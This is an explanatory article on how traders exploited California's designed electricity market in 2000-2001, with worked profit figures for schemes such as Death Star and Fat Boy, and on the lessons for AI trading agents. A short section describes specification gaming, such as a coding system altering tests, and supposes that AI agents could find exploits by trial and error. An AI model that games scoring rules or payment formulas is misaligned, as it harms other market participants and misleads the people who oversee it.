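# What electricity market gaming teaches about AI agents exploiting designed market rules

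## What is a designed electricity market, and what does it mean to exploit its rules?

In a wholesale electricity market, the owners of power plants sell electricity to the companies that deliver it to homes and businesses. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), a non-profit, runs most of the state's wholesale market and grid. It works under a tariff, a legally binding rulebook that it files with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator of wholesale power. Software applies the tariff by collecting bids, selecting plants and, after delivery, calculating what each participant owes or is owed, a step called settlement.

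Since CAISO's market opened in 1998, traders have repeatedly found exploits in it. An exploit uses a market's rules as written to collect money for something their designers never meant to reward. Regulators and CAISO's staff documented many of these exploits in detail. Their record may now be useful outside the power industry, because AI systems have started to buy and sell for their users in markets that also run on software and written rules.

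### Why electricity needs a designed market

Power plants have to produce, at every moment, almost exactly what customers are using at that moment. If they fall short, the grid's frequency drops, and the operator may have to cut customers off to save the rest of the system. Few other goods behave like this. Borenstein (2002), in *The Trouble With Electricity Markets*, listed what makes electricity so volatile: demand is hard to forecast and barely responds to price, plants have strict production limits, and storage cost too much to help. (Batteries have since weakened the last point.)

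Transmission lines add a second constraint. Each line can carry only so much power, and whether it has room for another sale depends on what everyone else is sending. Two companies that agree on a deal privately can't know whether the grid can deliver it. Somebody who can see the whole network has to decide which plants run, and somebody has to write the rules for how those plants get paid. The market is "designed" in the sense that it exists only because of those written rules.

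### California's design, 1998 to 2001

A 1996 California law set up two institutions. The California Power Exchange ran the day-ahead market, an auction for the next day's power. CAISO operated the grid and ran the real-time market, which corrected for what plants actually produced and customers actually used. The law covered three private utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas and Electric, which all had to buy and sell through the Exchange. Together they served almost three-quarters of the state's electricity users, according to *Causes and Lessons of the California Electricity Crisis* (Farmer, Zimmerman and Cohen, 2001), a paper for the US Congress.

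FERC's staff report *Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (2003) describes the daily routine. At 7 a.m. the Exchange held 24 auctions, one for each hour of the next day. Each auction ranked the offers from cheapest to most expensive and paid every winner the price at which supply met demand. At 10 a.m. the Exchange sent CAISO a schedule showing which plants would serve which demand. Other licensed intermediaries, known as scheduling coordinators, submitted their own schedules. In each schedule, planned supply had to equal planned demand. CAISO then checked whether the transmission lines could carry all the scheduled power, and by 1 p.m. it had calculated a charge for any line that was overbooked. On the day of delivery, CAISO used software to raise or lower plants' output every ten minutes, in order of their bids.

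A schedule was only a statement of intent, and CAISO had little power to punish a false one. It also could not see what traders were doing in neighbouring states. Kleit (2017), in *Market Manipulation in California's Electricity Markets*, compares these gaps to a giant "kick me" sign. Kleit, an economist who once did paid work for Enron, the Houston energy company at the centre of the later scandal, is more sympathetic to the traders than FERC was. But Kleit and FERC largely agree about these gaps.

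**Congestion.** For pricing, CAISO divided most of the state into two zones, north and south of a transmission corridor named Path 15, and added a third between them in 2000. When schedules from one zone to the other exceeded the capacity of the lines, everyone scheduling power in the crowded direction paid a fee per megawatt-hour (MWh). CAISO's *Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (1999) explains that anyone scheduling power in the opposite direction received the same fee, called a congestion payment, because such a schedule appeared to free up room. With a fee of $20 per MWh, a trader who scheduled 100 megawatts against the flow for one hour would collect $2,000. The trader earned this payment by having the schedule accepted.

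**Reserves.** CAISO also bought ancillary services, the spare capacity that keeps supply equal to demand when a plant fails or a forecast is wrong. The four main kinds ranged from capacity at plants that adjusted their output continuously on CAISO's signal to slower "replacement" reserves. In July 1998, during the first summer's heat wave, the price of replacement reserves, which had no cap, reached $5,000 per megawatt and, four days later, $9,999. According to CAISO, it stopped there only because bidders assumed that the software, which could accept 17 digits, accepted only four.

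CAISO capped reserve prices at $500 the next day, and at $250 later that month. The real-time market had a cap from the start, because staff discovered just before opening that a software fault could set prices higher than the plants in use would justify. That cap also held down prices in the Exchange's auction, because no buyer would pay more than the cap for tomorrow's power when they could wait a day and pay no more than the cap. By early summer 2000 the real-time cap stood at $750. CAISO cut it to $500 in July and $250 in August.

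The most dangerous part of the design was a freeze on retail prices, which lay outside the auctions. The state fixed what the utilities could charge their customers until 2002, or until they had recovered "stranded costs", the value that older plants and contracts lost because of the restructuring. Meanwhile the utilities sold all their fossil-fuel plants, and the rules discouraged them from signing long-term contracts to replace that power. Farmer and colleagues estimated that the utilities relied on short-term purchases for about half of the power their customers used. Harvard Magazine's *The California Meltdown* (2001) called the result one of the largest "uncovered shorts" in any market, because the utilities had promised power at a fixed price without securing it at a fixed cost. The promise looked safe because everyone expected wholesale prices to fall.

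Average wholesale prices were about $32 per MWh in April 2000, $167 in June and $264 in December, according to the monthly figures that Kleit reproduces. On 14 June 2000 PG&E cut power to 100,000 customers in San Francisco. The requirement to trade through the Exchange ended on 15 December, according to FERC's *Addressing the 2000–2001 Western Energy Crisis* (2005), and the Exchange shut down in January 2001. That month CAISO ordered rolling blackouts and the state began buying power for the utilities. PG&E filed for bankruptcy on 6 April. FERC imposed price limits on 19 June, and by September the average price had fallen to about $51. Enron went bankrupt in December.

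Drought, expensive natural gas and sellers' conduct all contributed to the price rise, though economists still argue about how much each contributed. The Exchange never reopened. CAISO now runs the day-ahead market itself, and in May 2026 it opened a wider version that includes the Northwestern utility PacifiCorp (Baustin, 2026, *California launches new Western electricity market*).

### Make-whole payments

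Sometimes a grid operator switches on a plant and the market price turns out to be lower than the plant's bid. Owners would be reluctant to offer their plants on those terms, so the operator pays them the difference. This is called a make-whole payment, and CAISO's main type is bid cost recovery.

FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), which settled a case against J.P. Morgan's energy-trading arm, gives a simple example. A plant bids $50 per MWh, CAISO's system commits it to run, and the market price is $30. CAISO adds $20 so that the plant receives its full bid. A second example concerns a plant's minimum load, the lowest level at which it can run reliably. If the owner bids $5,000 for 50 MWh at that level, the bid is $100 per MWh, and at a market price of $30, CAISO owes another $70 per MWh.

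The word "cost" in "bid cost recovery" is misleading because CAISO guaranteed the price the owner had submitted. For minimum load, the tariff let owners submit up to twice their estimated costs. A plant could therefore lose money at market prices and still be very profitable if its owner could get the software to switch it on.

Payments like this are a good place to look for exploits. *U.S. Electric Markets Abusive Practices*, a presentation by a member of FERC's enforcement staff (Matson, 2021), describes "settlement games" as drawing on a stream of money from a source other than the competitive price. Make-whole payments and congestion payments both fit that description. A buyer in an ordinary sale can refuse a bad deal, but a formula sets these payments and the operator spreads the bill over others in the market.

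### Exploit, arbitrage, market power, manipulation

People use these words loosely, often for the same conduct, but they mean different things. Much of the argument about California is over which word applies.

One **exploit** from the market's opening year involved the "must-run" contracts that CAISO had with plants it needed for local reliability. Under the original version, each time CAISO called on a plant, it paid the plant's running costs plus a share of its annual fixed costs. If running costs are $25 per MWh, the share of fixed costs is $15 and the market price is $30, an owner makes $5 per MWh over running costs by selling in the market, but $15 by staying out and waiting for CAISO's call. The contracts were meant to keep needed plants available, but they gave owners a reason to keep them out of the market. CAISO noticed the incentive during the first year and proposed paying part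 of the fixed costs up front.

**Arbitrage** is buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. A trader who expects power to cost $30 in the day-ahead market and $40 in real time buys day-ahead and sells in real time. The purchases raise the day-ahead price and the sales lower the real-time price, which narrows the gap, a result economists generally approve of.

California's rules created some of the price gaps that traders exploited. Traders bought power under the state's price cap and sold it in neighbouring states that had no cap, and some of them defended this as ordinary economics. Kleit goes further and treats much of what Enron and others did as arbitrage and hedging that reduced the damage. That view is reasonable for trades that moved real power to buyers who valued it more, but much weaker for trades that depended on false schedules. FERC's investigators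 considered the deliberate use of false information fundamental to some of Enron's strategies.

**Market power** is the ability of a large seller or buyer to move the price by withholding supply or demand. It doesn't require a flaw in the rules. For example, a company with ten 100-megawatt plants, each costing $30 per MWh to run, makes $10,000 an hour when the market price is $40. If it shuts one plant and the tighter supply raises the price to $60, the other nine make $27,000 an hour. Electricity is unusually prone to this because few plants have capacity to spare on a hot afternoon, and customers on fixed retail prices have no reason to use less when the wholesale price rises. The categories can overlap, since an owner who kept a must-run plant out of the market might also raise the price its other plants receive.

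**Market manipulation** is a legal category for conduct that is forbidden because it is deceptive or distorts a market. The surveillance staff at FERC (2021) look for a "tool", usually trading that makes little economic sense by itself, and for a position elsewhere that benefits from it. In a case that fits this pattern, FERC staff alleged that in May 2011 the trading firm ETRACOM placed loss-making "virtual" offers, which are sales with no power plant behind them, at New Melones, a pricing point on CAISO's grid. According to the staff, the offers were meant to lower the day-ahead price and make the lines into California look congested, which raised the value of contracts the firm held that paid out on congestion. FERC set out these allegations in its order without endorsing them.

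Not every exploit legally counts as manipulation. California's tariff defined "gaming" as "taking unfair advantage of the rules and procedures" in a way that harms the market's efficiency and its consumers. But it didn't list any specific schemes, and a trader and a regulator can disagree for years about what counts as "unfair".

### AI agents and the letter of the rules

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can bid, negotiate, pay or take other actions without a person approving each one. The test environment *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) models markets in which such agents search and transact on people's behalf. A market where agents act for both the buyers and the sellers is an AI-to-AI marketplace.

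Small markets in which AI agents trade already exist. *Project Deal* describes a week-long classified-ads market that the AI company Anthropic ran for staff in its San Francisco office, with its model Claude representing both parties to every deal. The 69 participants had $100 each, and Claude interviewed them beforehand about what they would sell, what they wanted and at what price, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026). Larger markets will need more rules. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) reviews the technical standards that let agents reach a resource, pay for it and prove their identity, and finds that none of them determines who gets the resource when many agents want the same one. Electricity markets have used auctions and payment formulas to make that decision every hour for decades.

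Exploiting these formulas resembles a familiar problem in AI. Developers train an AI system on an objective that a computer can score, and the system sometimes scores well without doing what the developers wanted. Researchers call this specification gaming. For example, a coding system scored on passing tests might alter the tests. CAISO faced a similar problem. Its market software used a written standard to decide which bids to accept, but could apply that standard only to the numbers traders entered. In the J.P. Morgan case, FERC's enforcement staff concluded that the company had submitted bids that "falsely appeared economic" to the software and that led to payments far above market prices.

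Investigators could read the presentations of J.P. Morgan's traders and ask them what they had intended, but an AI agent may have no such intention to find. An agent that tries many bids and keeps the most profitable one could arrive at the same exploit as a trader who had studied the tariff for months, even if it never represented what the payment was for.

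## How did traders profit from California's rules in 2000 and 2001?

Enron ran its West Coast electricity trading from Portland, Oregon. When traders there found a formula that worked, they e-mailed it around the office and colleagues suggested nicknames until one stuck, according to a magazine article that Consumer Watchdog reprinted. Fat Boy, Death Star and Get Shorty got their names this way.

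By October 2000 Enron was preparing for investigations. Tim Belden, the head of its trading operation, described the strategies at company meetings that month, and the Washington State Attorney General's Office later found handwritten notes of the meetings. Two lawyers, Christian Yoder and Stephen Hall, then wrote up the strategies for Enron in a memo with two nearly identical versions, dated 6 and 8 December 2000. The Electricity Forum reported that the chairman of Stoel Rives, the Portland law firm where Hall worked, called the memo "an initial fact-finding report". FERC published the memo in May 2002. A week later senators quoted from it at a hearing transcribed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Enron* (2005).

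CAISO's market monitor then searched its own records for the same kinds of trades by Enron and other firms. CAISO's *Analysis of Trading and Scheduling Strategies Described in Enron Memos* (2002) covers ten practices and gives dollar figures for most of those that appeared in CAISO's accounts. The figures count the money firms received from trades that fit each pattern. CAISO deliberately used broad search criteria, so the figures include some innocent trades.

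### Fat Boy

Fat Boy got around the rule that every schedule had to balance supply with demand. A plant inside California could produce more than its schedule showed, and CAISO would pay its owner the real-time price for the surplus. An importer couldn't do this, because it had to schedule its power on the lines into the state in advance, and it couldn't schedule supply without matching demand.

So Enron reported demand that didn't exist. If its customers needed 500 MW, it told CAISO that they needed 1,000 MW and scheduled 1,000 MW of supply to match. All the power arrived, the customers used half of it, and CAISO paid Enron the real-time price for the rest. CAISO found that Enron routinely overstated its demand by 500 to 1,000 MW during 2000, roughly doubling the true figure.

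The real-time price was attractive because the three big utilities were doing the opposite, buying less power a day ahead than they expected their customers to use. FERC's staff concluded that the utilities' schedules were false too, and examined PG&E's bids for one hour, noon to 1 p.m. on 26 August 2000. PG&E expected its customers to use 9,060 MW. In the Exchange's day-ahead auction, it offered to buy all of that only if the price was $75 per MWh or less, and only half of it at $200. The auction cleared at $249.39, just under the $250 cap on the real-time market, and PG&E bought 3,813 MW. CAISO had to find the remaining 5,200 MW or more in real time, in a market built to supply less than 5 percent of demand. PG&E did this to save money, since buying less a day ahead held down the price of all the power it bought there.

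The utilities were hiding some of their demand and Enron was inventing demand, so their false reports partly cancelled out. Some people at CAISO seem to have found this convenient. Reliant, which owned power plants but had no customers to schedule, told FERC's staff that CAISO had created an artificial demand point for it so that its schedules would balance.

The utilities paid for Fat Boy because they were the buyers short of power in real time, but they did get electricity. Enron also took a risk. On the weekend of 20 and 21 May 2000, unexpectedly high demand pushed the real-time price to the $750 cap while Exchange prices stayed between $40 and $50. On Monday, Enron and Powerex, a power trader from British Columbia, overscheduled by 1,000 to 2,000 MW and did well. On Tuesday they overscheduled by more than 1,000 MW again, but the real-time price fell to around $200 while the Exchange price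 rose to between $300 and $500, so they would have earned more by selling a day ahead.

CAISO's 2002 analysis has no dollar figure for Fat Boy. *Prepared Direct Testimony of Dr. Eric Hildebrandt* (2004) presented FERC with a follow-up study in which CAISO looked for overstated demand at every firm. By then CAISO regarded the trade as a way of withholding power from the day-ahead market, and it thought the trade's effect on prices could not be measured separately from that of the other strategies. Enron also had an opposite trade, called Thin Man, for times when California's prices were low. In that trade, Enron understated demand and exported the difference.

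### Get Shorty

CAISO bought most of its reserves a day ahead. It then ran a final, hour-ahead market a few hours before delivery, in which a supplier could cancel its commitment by buying the reserves back at the new price. A trader who sold 100 MW of reserves at $60 per megawatt and bought them back at $20 would collect a net $4,000 from CAISO for that hour without having to provide the reserves. CAISO passed the cost of reserves on to the companies that served customers.

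The tariff allowed buybacks, which FERC had approved in 1998 as a legitimate form of arbitrage. A company with a real plant on standby could use them without making any false statement. But Enron's traders also sold reserves when they had no plant to provide them, which meant naming a false source in the bid. Enron's staff called these sales "paper trading". Jeffrey Richter, who managed Enron's short-term California desk, admitted in a 2003 plea agreement that the company had offered reserves "that we did not have, or did not intend to supply".

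CAISO estimated that all firms together made a net gain of about $60 million from buybacks through May 2002, including about $5 million for Enron. Gains outweighed losses by roughly twenty to one, so the firms were very good at guessing when the price would fall. CAISO could not tell how much of the $60 million came from reserves that didn't exist. It could check only whether firms delivered when it called on reserves they had not bought back. Enron failed to deliver 28 percent of the energy that CAISO called for in June 2000 and 1 percent in July.

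One CAISO employee tried to stop the buybacks without changing any rule. The employee phoned an Enron trader and suggested bidding $91.86, the maximum at the time, to make the hour-ahead price too high for buybacks to be profitable. The trader bid the maximum. CAISO's chief executive, Terry Winter, told senators that CAISO had fired the employee, in a hearing published as the Senate Energy Committee's *Energy Market Manipulation* (2002).

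### Exports and Ricochet

The simplest trade in the memo was to buy power in California, where prices were capped, and sell it in a state without a cap. In the memo's example, reported by Rampton, a trader bought at $250 per MWh and sold at $1,200. Yoder and Hall saw no problem with the trade "other than a public relations risk". The risk arose because California had declared a power emergency the day before.

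Traders did not need to give false information to export power, and the buyers outside California paid the higher price. The exports hurt Californians indirectly by leaving less power for them. Exports from May to October 2000 were 40 to 230 percent higher than in the same months of the previous two years, according to a federal audit that FERC's staff cited.

The price gap described in the memo was unusual that summer. CAISO had no record of what exporters received, but it compared its own real-time prices with those at the nearest trading hubs, in Arizona and on the Oregon border. From May to October, the outside prices rarely exceeded California's, and they fell each time CAISO lowered its cap. The serious gap opened in late November, when natural gas prices rose sharply and CAISO had to start paying more than $250 for imports.

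CAISO could pay more than the cap because the cap applied only to its formal real-time market. When that market ran short, CAISO's operators phoned sellers directly and paid what they asked, and the companies serving customers bore the cost. A strategy called Ricochet, also known as megawatt laundering, exploited these out-of-market purchases. A company bought power in the Exchange's day-ahead auction, sent it to a partner in another state for a small fee, and sold it back to CAISO as an import. If the company paid $200 per MWh in the auction and $5 to the partner, and CAISO paid $400, the company made $195 per MWh on electricity that might never have needed to leave California.

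CAISO watched for this throughout the summer and autumn of 2000 and rarely saw an out-of-market price above the cap. In the first week of December, most of its real-time power came from out-of-market imports. Ten firms might have made close to $10 million from Ricochet that week, according to CAISO's data, with Puget Sound Energy and Powerex making the most and Enron ranking sixth. FERC's staff considered this a use of market power as well as an exploit, since the sellers waited until CAISO could not refuse. The $10 million excludes all cases in which one company exported the power and another brought it back, because CAISO could not connect the two transactions.

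Traders could also misdescribe the power they sold across the border. "Firm" power is backed by reserves, while the supplier of "non-firm" power may cut it off. The memo described buying non-firm power and selling it into California as firm. An operator that receives a firm import assumes the sender holds the reserves, so in this case nobody would be holding any. CAISO knew of no specific instance, but the trade is hard to detect unless the original supplier reports it.

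### Congestion payments for cancelled power

Several of the memo's strategies relied on congestion payments, which came from everyone who scheduled power in the congested direction. CAISO calculated these payments before delivery and didn't take them back if the power never moved.

The crudest version used non-firm exports. When a line into California was overbooked, Enron scheduled an export over it, collected the payment, and cancelled the export after the hour-ahead market closed, which left the line as congested as before. Enron made $54,000 this way on three days between 14 June and 20 July 2000, and CAISO banned the practice on 21 July. Duke Energy also received $33,500 for non-firm schedules it cancelled during two hours in May, though CAISO could not say whether Duke had planned to cancel them.

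The ban covered only non-firm power, so a trader could still cancel a firm export and be paid for it. CAISO counted about $3 million in congestion payments between January 2000 and June 2002 for schedules that were later cut. CAISO itself made only about 8 percent of those cuts by value, because of line problems. For the rest, San Diego Gas and Electric, Morgan Stanley and Sempra Energy Trading each received over $500,000, and Enron received about $131,000. Many of these cuts may have had ordinary causes, such as a failed plant, and CAISO often logged no reason.

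The memo also described a variant that didn't need a cancellation. A trader who failed to deliver scheduled power had to buy it from CAISO at the real-time price, which could not exceed the cap. If the congestion fee on a line was $300 and the cap was $250, the trader could collect $300 for promising power that did not exist, pay at most $250 to cover it and keep at least $50. This only worked when the fee exceeded the cap, which had happened about 50 times since 1998.

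### Schedules on dead lines

When a line at the state border went out of service, CAISO's software could not reject the schedules on it. CAISO instead set the line's capacity to 0.03 MW, because a true zero slowed the calculation. The software then treated the line as extremely congested and searched for schedules in the opposite direction to cancel out the flow. CAISO owed a congestion payment for each of those schedules, and still owed it after cancelling everything on the line shortly before delivery.

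In a trade that Enron's traders called "wheel-out", a trader could schedule power over a transmission line that was out of service, knowing that CAISO would cancel the schedule and pay anyway. Any trader could find such a line because CAISO announced outages to the whole market. The money came from companies that had scheduled power in the opposite direction, which could have avoided paying by not scheduling power on that line.

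FERC's staff traced the congestion trades back to 25 May 1999, when Enron scheduled 2,900 MW over a line between southern California and Nevada that had room for 15 MW. The Exchange investigated, and Enron paid to settle the case.

From April 1998 to June 2002, firms collected $6.6 million for scheduling power on transmission lines that were out of service. Half of that came from a five-hour outage on 28 May 2000 at Four Corners, a connection to the Southwest. Enron received only about $323,000 of the total. Electric Clearinghouse, a Dynegy company, received $2.1 million, Powerex $1.4 million and Sempra $855,000.

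It is hard to say how much of this was deliberate. CAISO checked when it had approved each outage and found that traders had had plenty of time to learn of the outage in cases accounting for about 10 percent of the money paid since 2000. For nearly all the rest, CAISO couldn't tell from its records. Powerex told FERC's staff that it kept standing offers to relieve congestion at the border, and that it was paid whenever CAISO took a line out of service without first asking it to remove those offers. If so, Powerex could profit from an outage without anyone at the company noticing it.

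### Death Star

Death Star used what CAISO calls a circular schedule. A trader scheduled power into California at one point and out at another, against the flow on a crowded line. The trader then scheduled the same amount back to the starting point over lines CAISO didn't operate. According to the memo, Enron received a congestion payment "without actually moving any energy or relieving any congestion".

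CAISO's *Addendum to October 4, 2002 Report on Analysis of Trading and Scheduling* (2003) describes a typical route in which 25 MW enters California from Oregon and leaves for Arizona at Palo Verde. On paper, this power crosses four possible bottlenecks from north to south, including Path 15 and Path 26. The prices below are assumptions.

- Too many schedules run from south to north on Path 15, and CAISO sets the congestion fee there at $40 per MWh. The trader's schedule runs the other way, so for one hour CAISO owes the trader 25 × $40 = $1,000.
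- The trader schedules 25 MW from Arizona back to Oregon over outside lines, whose owners charge $10 per MWh, or $250.
- The loop is now closed. No plant has produced anything for it and no customer has used anything, and the trader keeps $750.

If another line on the route is crowded from north to south, the trader has to pay the fee there. The hourly profit on Q megawatts is therefore

profit = Q × (fees received − fees paid − cost of the return route).

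With a fee of $15 on Path 26, the trader in the example earns 25 × ($40 − $15 − $10) = $375. A trader could calculate this before committing to anything, and could repeat the trade every hour that it remained profitable.

CAISO's records showed an import and an export of equal size, as they would for an honest sale from Oregon to Arizona. The return leg ran over lines that others owned, including public utilities like the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power. An Enron document about a similar arrangement with Public Service of New Mexico (PNM) said CAISO "will not even be aware that PNM is in the path".

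The software made matters worse by assuming that power follows its scheduled route. Electricity spreads over every available line, so even an honest schedule might relieve congestion on a line less than the software calculated.

Not every roundabout route was a trick. The power company TransAlta told FERC's staff about trades it called "recirculation". When the lines inside California were full, it sent power from the south up to the Northwest over lines outside the state, then back down into northern California. The power was real, and CAISO sometimes asked TransAlta to help move it.

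CAISO found that firms received $21.5 million in congestion payments between 1998 and 2002 for matching imports and exports. Coral Power, a trading firm, received $6.4 million of that and Enron $5.3 million. CAISO called the total an upper bound because it includes honest sales across the state. But it omits any loop that two firms scheduled between them, so it is an upper bound only for loops that one firm ran alone.

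### Load Shift

Path 26 linked CAISO's southern zone to the small central one. CAISO auctioned "firm transmission rights" on the path, which entitled holders to a share of its congestion fees. Enron paid $3.6 million for rights to 1,000 MW from north to south, 62 percent of those available. Every $1 increase in the hourly fee was worth $1,000 an hour to Enron.

Load Shift was a way to raise the fee. Enron overstated its demand in the south by, say, 100 MW and understated it in the north by the same amount. Its schedule still balanced but appeared to need an extra 100 MW of capacity on Path 26. If that made the line look overbooked, everyone sending power south paid the fee, and Enron collected on its rights. It could then collect again by offering to reduce the false demand.

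Enron earned $34.6 million from its Path 26 rights between February 2000 and March 2001, almost ten times what it had paid for them. The timing of that income makes it weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the total alone would be. CAISO sorted the 998 congested hours by whether Enron's schedules could have caused the congestion.

| Hours on Path 26 | Number of hours | Enron's revenue |
|---|---|---|
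| Congested even if Enron had scheduled nothing | 879 | $33.9 million |
| Enron could have caused the congestion | 98 | $0.5 million |
| Enron could have caused it and was also paid to relieve it, as in the memo | 21 | $0.2 million |

About 2 percent of the revenue came in hours when Enron could have caused the congestion. CAISO also tested whether Enron's overstated demand raised the fee on a line that was already full, and estimated that this added between $1.4 million and $3.2 million at most.

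The utilities had far more influence on Path 26 than Enron did. PG&E understated its demand in the north, which made northern power appear available to send south, and PG&E and Southern California Edison often set the price for relieving congestion on the line. FERC's staff still called Load Shift a clear attempt to manipulate prices, because Enron submitted false schedules to try to change the congestion fee. But Enron made most of its money on Path 26 by buying the transmission rights cheaply.

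### How quickly other firms caught on

"Folks were quick to catch on," said Stan Cocke, a former Enron trader, in the article that Consumer Watchdog reprinted. Get Shorty is the best-documented case. CAISO's figures for the five firms that gained most, in millions of dollars, are these:

| Net gain from buying back reserves | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coral Power | 0 | 9.5 | 7.6 |
| Sempra Energy Trading | under 0.1 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
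| Avista Energy | 0 | 0.1 | 11.7 |
| Modesto Irrigation District | 0.3 | under 0.1 | 10.2 |
| Enron | under 0.1 | 5.1 | 0 |
| All firms | 0.4 | 21.4 | 38.0 |

The total grew more than fifty-fold in one year and then nearly doubled. Enron made nothing from buybacks in 2001, but other traders continued them. The payments that CAISO associated with Death Star also grew, from $0.8 million in 1999 to $5.1 million in 2000 and $8.0 million in 2001. They were still $7.5 million in 2002, after Enron's bankruptcy. Powerex's share rose from $17,000 in 2000 to $1.6 million in 2002.

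Enron taught some of these firms. It owned few power plants in the West, so it offered to handle the California market for small utilities and cities that owned some. An Enron handbook that FERC's staff obtained listed which of these partners to call in which market conditions. When California's prices were high, the instruction was to "generate or import and fake, or increase, load". Enron generally kept half of the profits on energy and a quarter of the profits on reserves, and the partner got the rest. Enron and four partners made about $1.1 million from reserves in May 2000 alone.

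The partners could see where the money came from. Avista's parent, then called Washington Water Power, had such an agreement with Enron for reserves, and Modesto was also on FERC's list of Enron's partners. By 2001 both were making more than $10 million from buybacks. The city of Glendale, another partner, told FERC's staff that it had not knowingly taken part in the strategies. It then found two memos in its own files explaining how to carry them out, one from Enron and one from Coral with the heading "Phantom Ancillary Services".

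Enron knew that other firms could learn by watching the market. In March 2001 an employee e-mailed the Portland traders about a new route for moving power from southern to northern California. The employee told them not to sell directly to other trading firms, especially Powerex, but to put a third company in between. If Powerex saw the route, the employee wrote, "I guarantee that they would try to schedule this".

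Other companies sometimes earned more than Enron from the same strategies, though. In 1999 Powerex received about $430,000 for scheduling power on transmission lines that were out of service, while Enron received less than $6,000. Modesto earned more than Enron from buybacks that year, and Williams, another energy company, collected six times as much as Enron from matching imports and exports. These figures include honest trades, so they can't establish who invented each strategy. They suggest that several firms found the same weaknesses independently, as one would expect when everyone reads the same tariff and sees the same prices.

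CAISO banned the non-firm export exploit within six weeks of Enron's first successful use, and no other firm clearly used it. CAISO's records eventually linked 37 companies and public agencies to the exploits that stayed open longer.

### Four flaws behind the exploits

CAISO paid traders for their plans even if they didn't carry them out. Traders exploited this by scheduling exports they later cancelled and by scheduling power on lines that were out of service. Enron also sold reserves a day ahead without a plant to supply them, a practice known as paper trading. In each case, not delivering was more profitable because it avoided the cost of delivery.

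**The same product had two prices.** Power for a given hour could cost $50 in the Exchange and $750 in real time, and reserves were worth less in the next day's last round than in the auction the day before. Arbitrage usually narrows such gaps, but in California the price caps and the utilities' reluctance to buy a day ahead kept bringing them back. Traders used Fat Boy, exports and the honest form of Get Shorty to profit from these gaps. These trades are harder to condemn than the others because the power or the reserves were often real.

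**CAISO's software modelled the grid inaccurately.** It divided the grid into a few large zones, assumed that power followed its scheduled route, and could not detect that a line was out of service. It also accepted whatever location a trader gave for its demand, which Load Shift tried to exploit. An engineer looking at the actual lines would have seen that a 25 MW loop with no power plant relieved no congestion, but CAISO based payments on its model.

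**CAISO could not see trades outside its own system.** Ricochet and Death Star both depended on part of the transaction taking place in another state or on transmission lines that CAISO did not control. "All I am able to see are the things inside California," Winter told the Senate Energy Committee. This also limits how far the estimates can be trusted. CAISO could count buybacks exactly because both halves of the trade were in its own accounts, but it had no record of what exporters earned outside the state, or of any Ricochet trade split between two firms. The exploits with the largest estimates therefore did not necessarily make the most money.

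## How much harm did the exploits do?

CAISO's estimates for the individual exploits add up to roughly $100 million between 1998 and mid-2002, and that total includes some honest trades. California's wholesale power bill rose by $6.9 billion between the summer of 1999 and the summer of 2000. Even if traders had made the whole $100 million in the summer of 2000, it would have been only about 1.5 percent of the increase.

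A trader's profit is a poor measure of the damage because an exploit that raises the market price costs every buyer money, and most of that money goes to sellers who took no part in it. Plants and imports supplied about 30,600 MWh to CAISO's system in an average hour of June 2000, so a price rise of $1 per MWh could have cost buyers up to $22 million that month. Estimating the harm from the exploits requires knowing what else was raising prices.

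### What drove the price rise

Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, estimated what power would have cost if no seller had been able to influence the price. For each hour from June 1998 to October 2000, they worked out how much demand was left for California's gas-fired plants after hydroelectric, nuclear and imported power. They reduced imports slightly, because a lower price would have attracted less power from other states. They ranked the gas plants by the cost of producing one more MWh, including fuel, maintenance and pollution permits. To mimic breakdowns, they removed plants at random, 100 times for each hour. Their estimate of the competitive price was the cost of the last plant needed, averaged over those 100 runs.

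In February 2000 the competitive price and the actual price were almost equal, at about $30. In August the competitive price was $76 and the actual price was $166. Over the whole summer, which they defined as June to October, the bill divides like this:

| Millions of dollars | Summer 1999 | Summer 2000 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of production in a competitive market | 950 | 2,428 | 21% |
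| Profit that cheaper plants would earn in a competitive market | 708 | 2,101 | 20% |
| Payments above the competitive level | 382 | 4,448 | 59% |
| Total | 2,040 | 8,977 | 100% |

The amount in the second row can arise without misconduct. Every plant receives the price of the most expensive plant in use, so higher gas prices raise a hydroelectric dam's income even though it burns no gas.

Borenstein and his co-authors attributed the 59 percent to market power, but they measured it as a remainder, so it includes anything else that kept prices above competitive levels, such as confusion among sellers or flaws in the market's design. The $4.4 billion therefore includes whatever the exploits added to prices, but nobody has separated that amount out. Most of the $4.4 billion was a transfer from buyers to sellers. The waste from running expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle was about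 $350 million.

Sellers were able to take much more in 2000 without a new trick. Imports in late summer fell to about half their 1999 level, and the average load on California's gas-fired plants rose from 5,690 to 10,007 MW. Each owner could charge more because fewer competitors could replace its output. Borenstein and colleagues found that percentage markups were roughly the same as in earlier years at any given level of demand on these plants. Using data on individual firms, Puller similarly concluded in *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market* that costs and demand explained more of the price rise than any change in the firms' conduct, and that prices stayed far below what a cartel would have charged.

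### The dispute over withheld power

Joskow and Kahn (2002), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior in California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, ran a similar calculation with public data. Southern California Edison, one of the utilities that had to buy at these prices, commissioned the research. Joskow and Kahn paid particular attention to the permits that plants around Los Angeles needed to emit nitrogen oxides. These permits cost a dollar or two per pound in early 2000 and about $35 by late August. With permits at $35, they calculated a competitive price of $105 per MWh for August, still $61 below the actual price. If imports had stayed at their 1999 level, the competitive price would have been $68.

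Scarcity and pollution rules mattered a good deal. But if scarcity explained all of the high prices, nearly every plant should have been running at full capacity whenever prices were high. Joskow and Kahn examined 96 hours in June 2000 when the price was high enough to make almost any gas plant profitable and no congestion kept southern power from moving north. They found a lot of idle capacity, more than CAISO's reserve purchases could account for.

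The economists William Hogan and Scott Harvey had already criticized an earlier version of this work in *On the Exercise of Market Power Through Strategic Withholding* (2001). They argued that a badly designed market and ordinary uncertainty could produce the same pattern. An owner has to decide hours before knowing the price whether to start a plant. A plant with a yearly emissions limit may save its running hours for later, and old plants break down. In their example, a unit called Alamitos 2 ran on 17 June and lost money once its start-up costs were counted.

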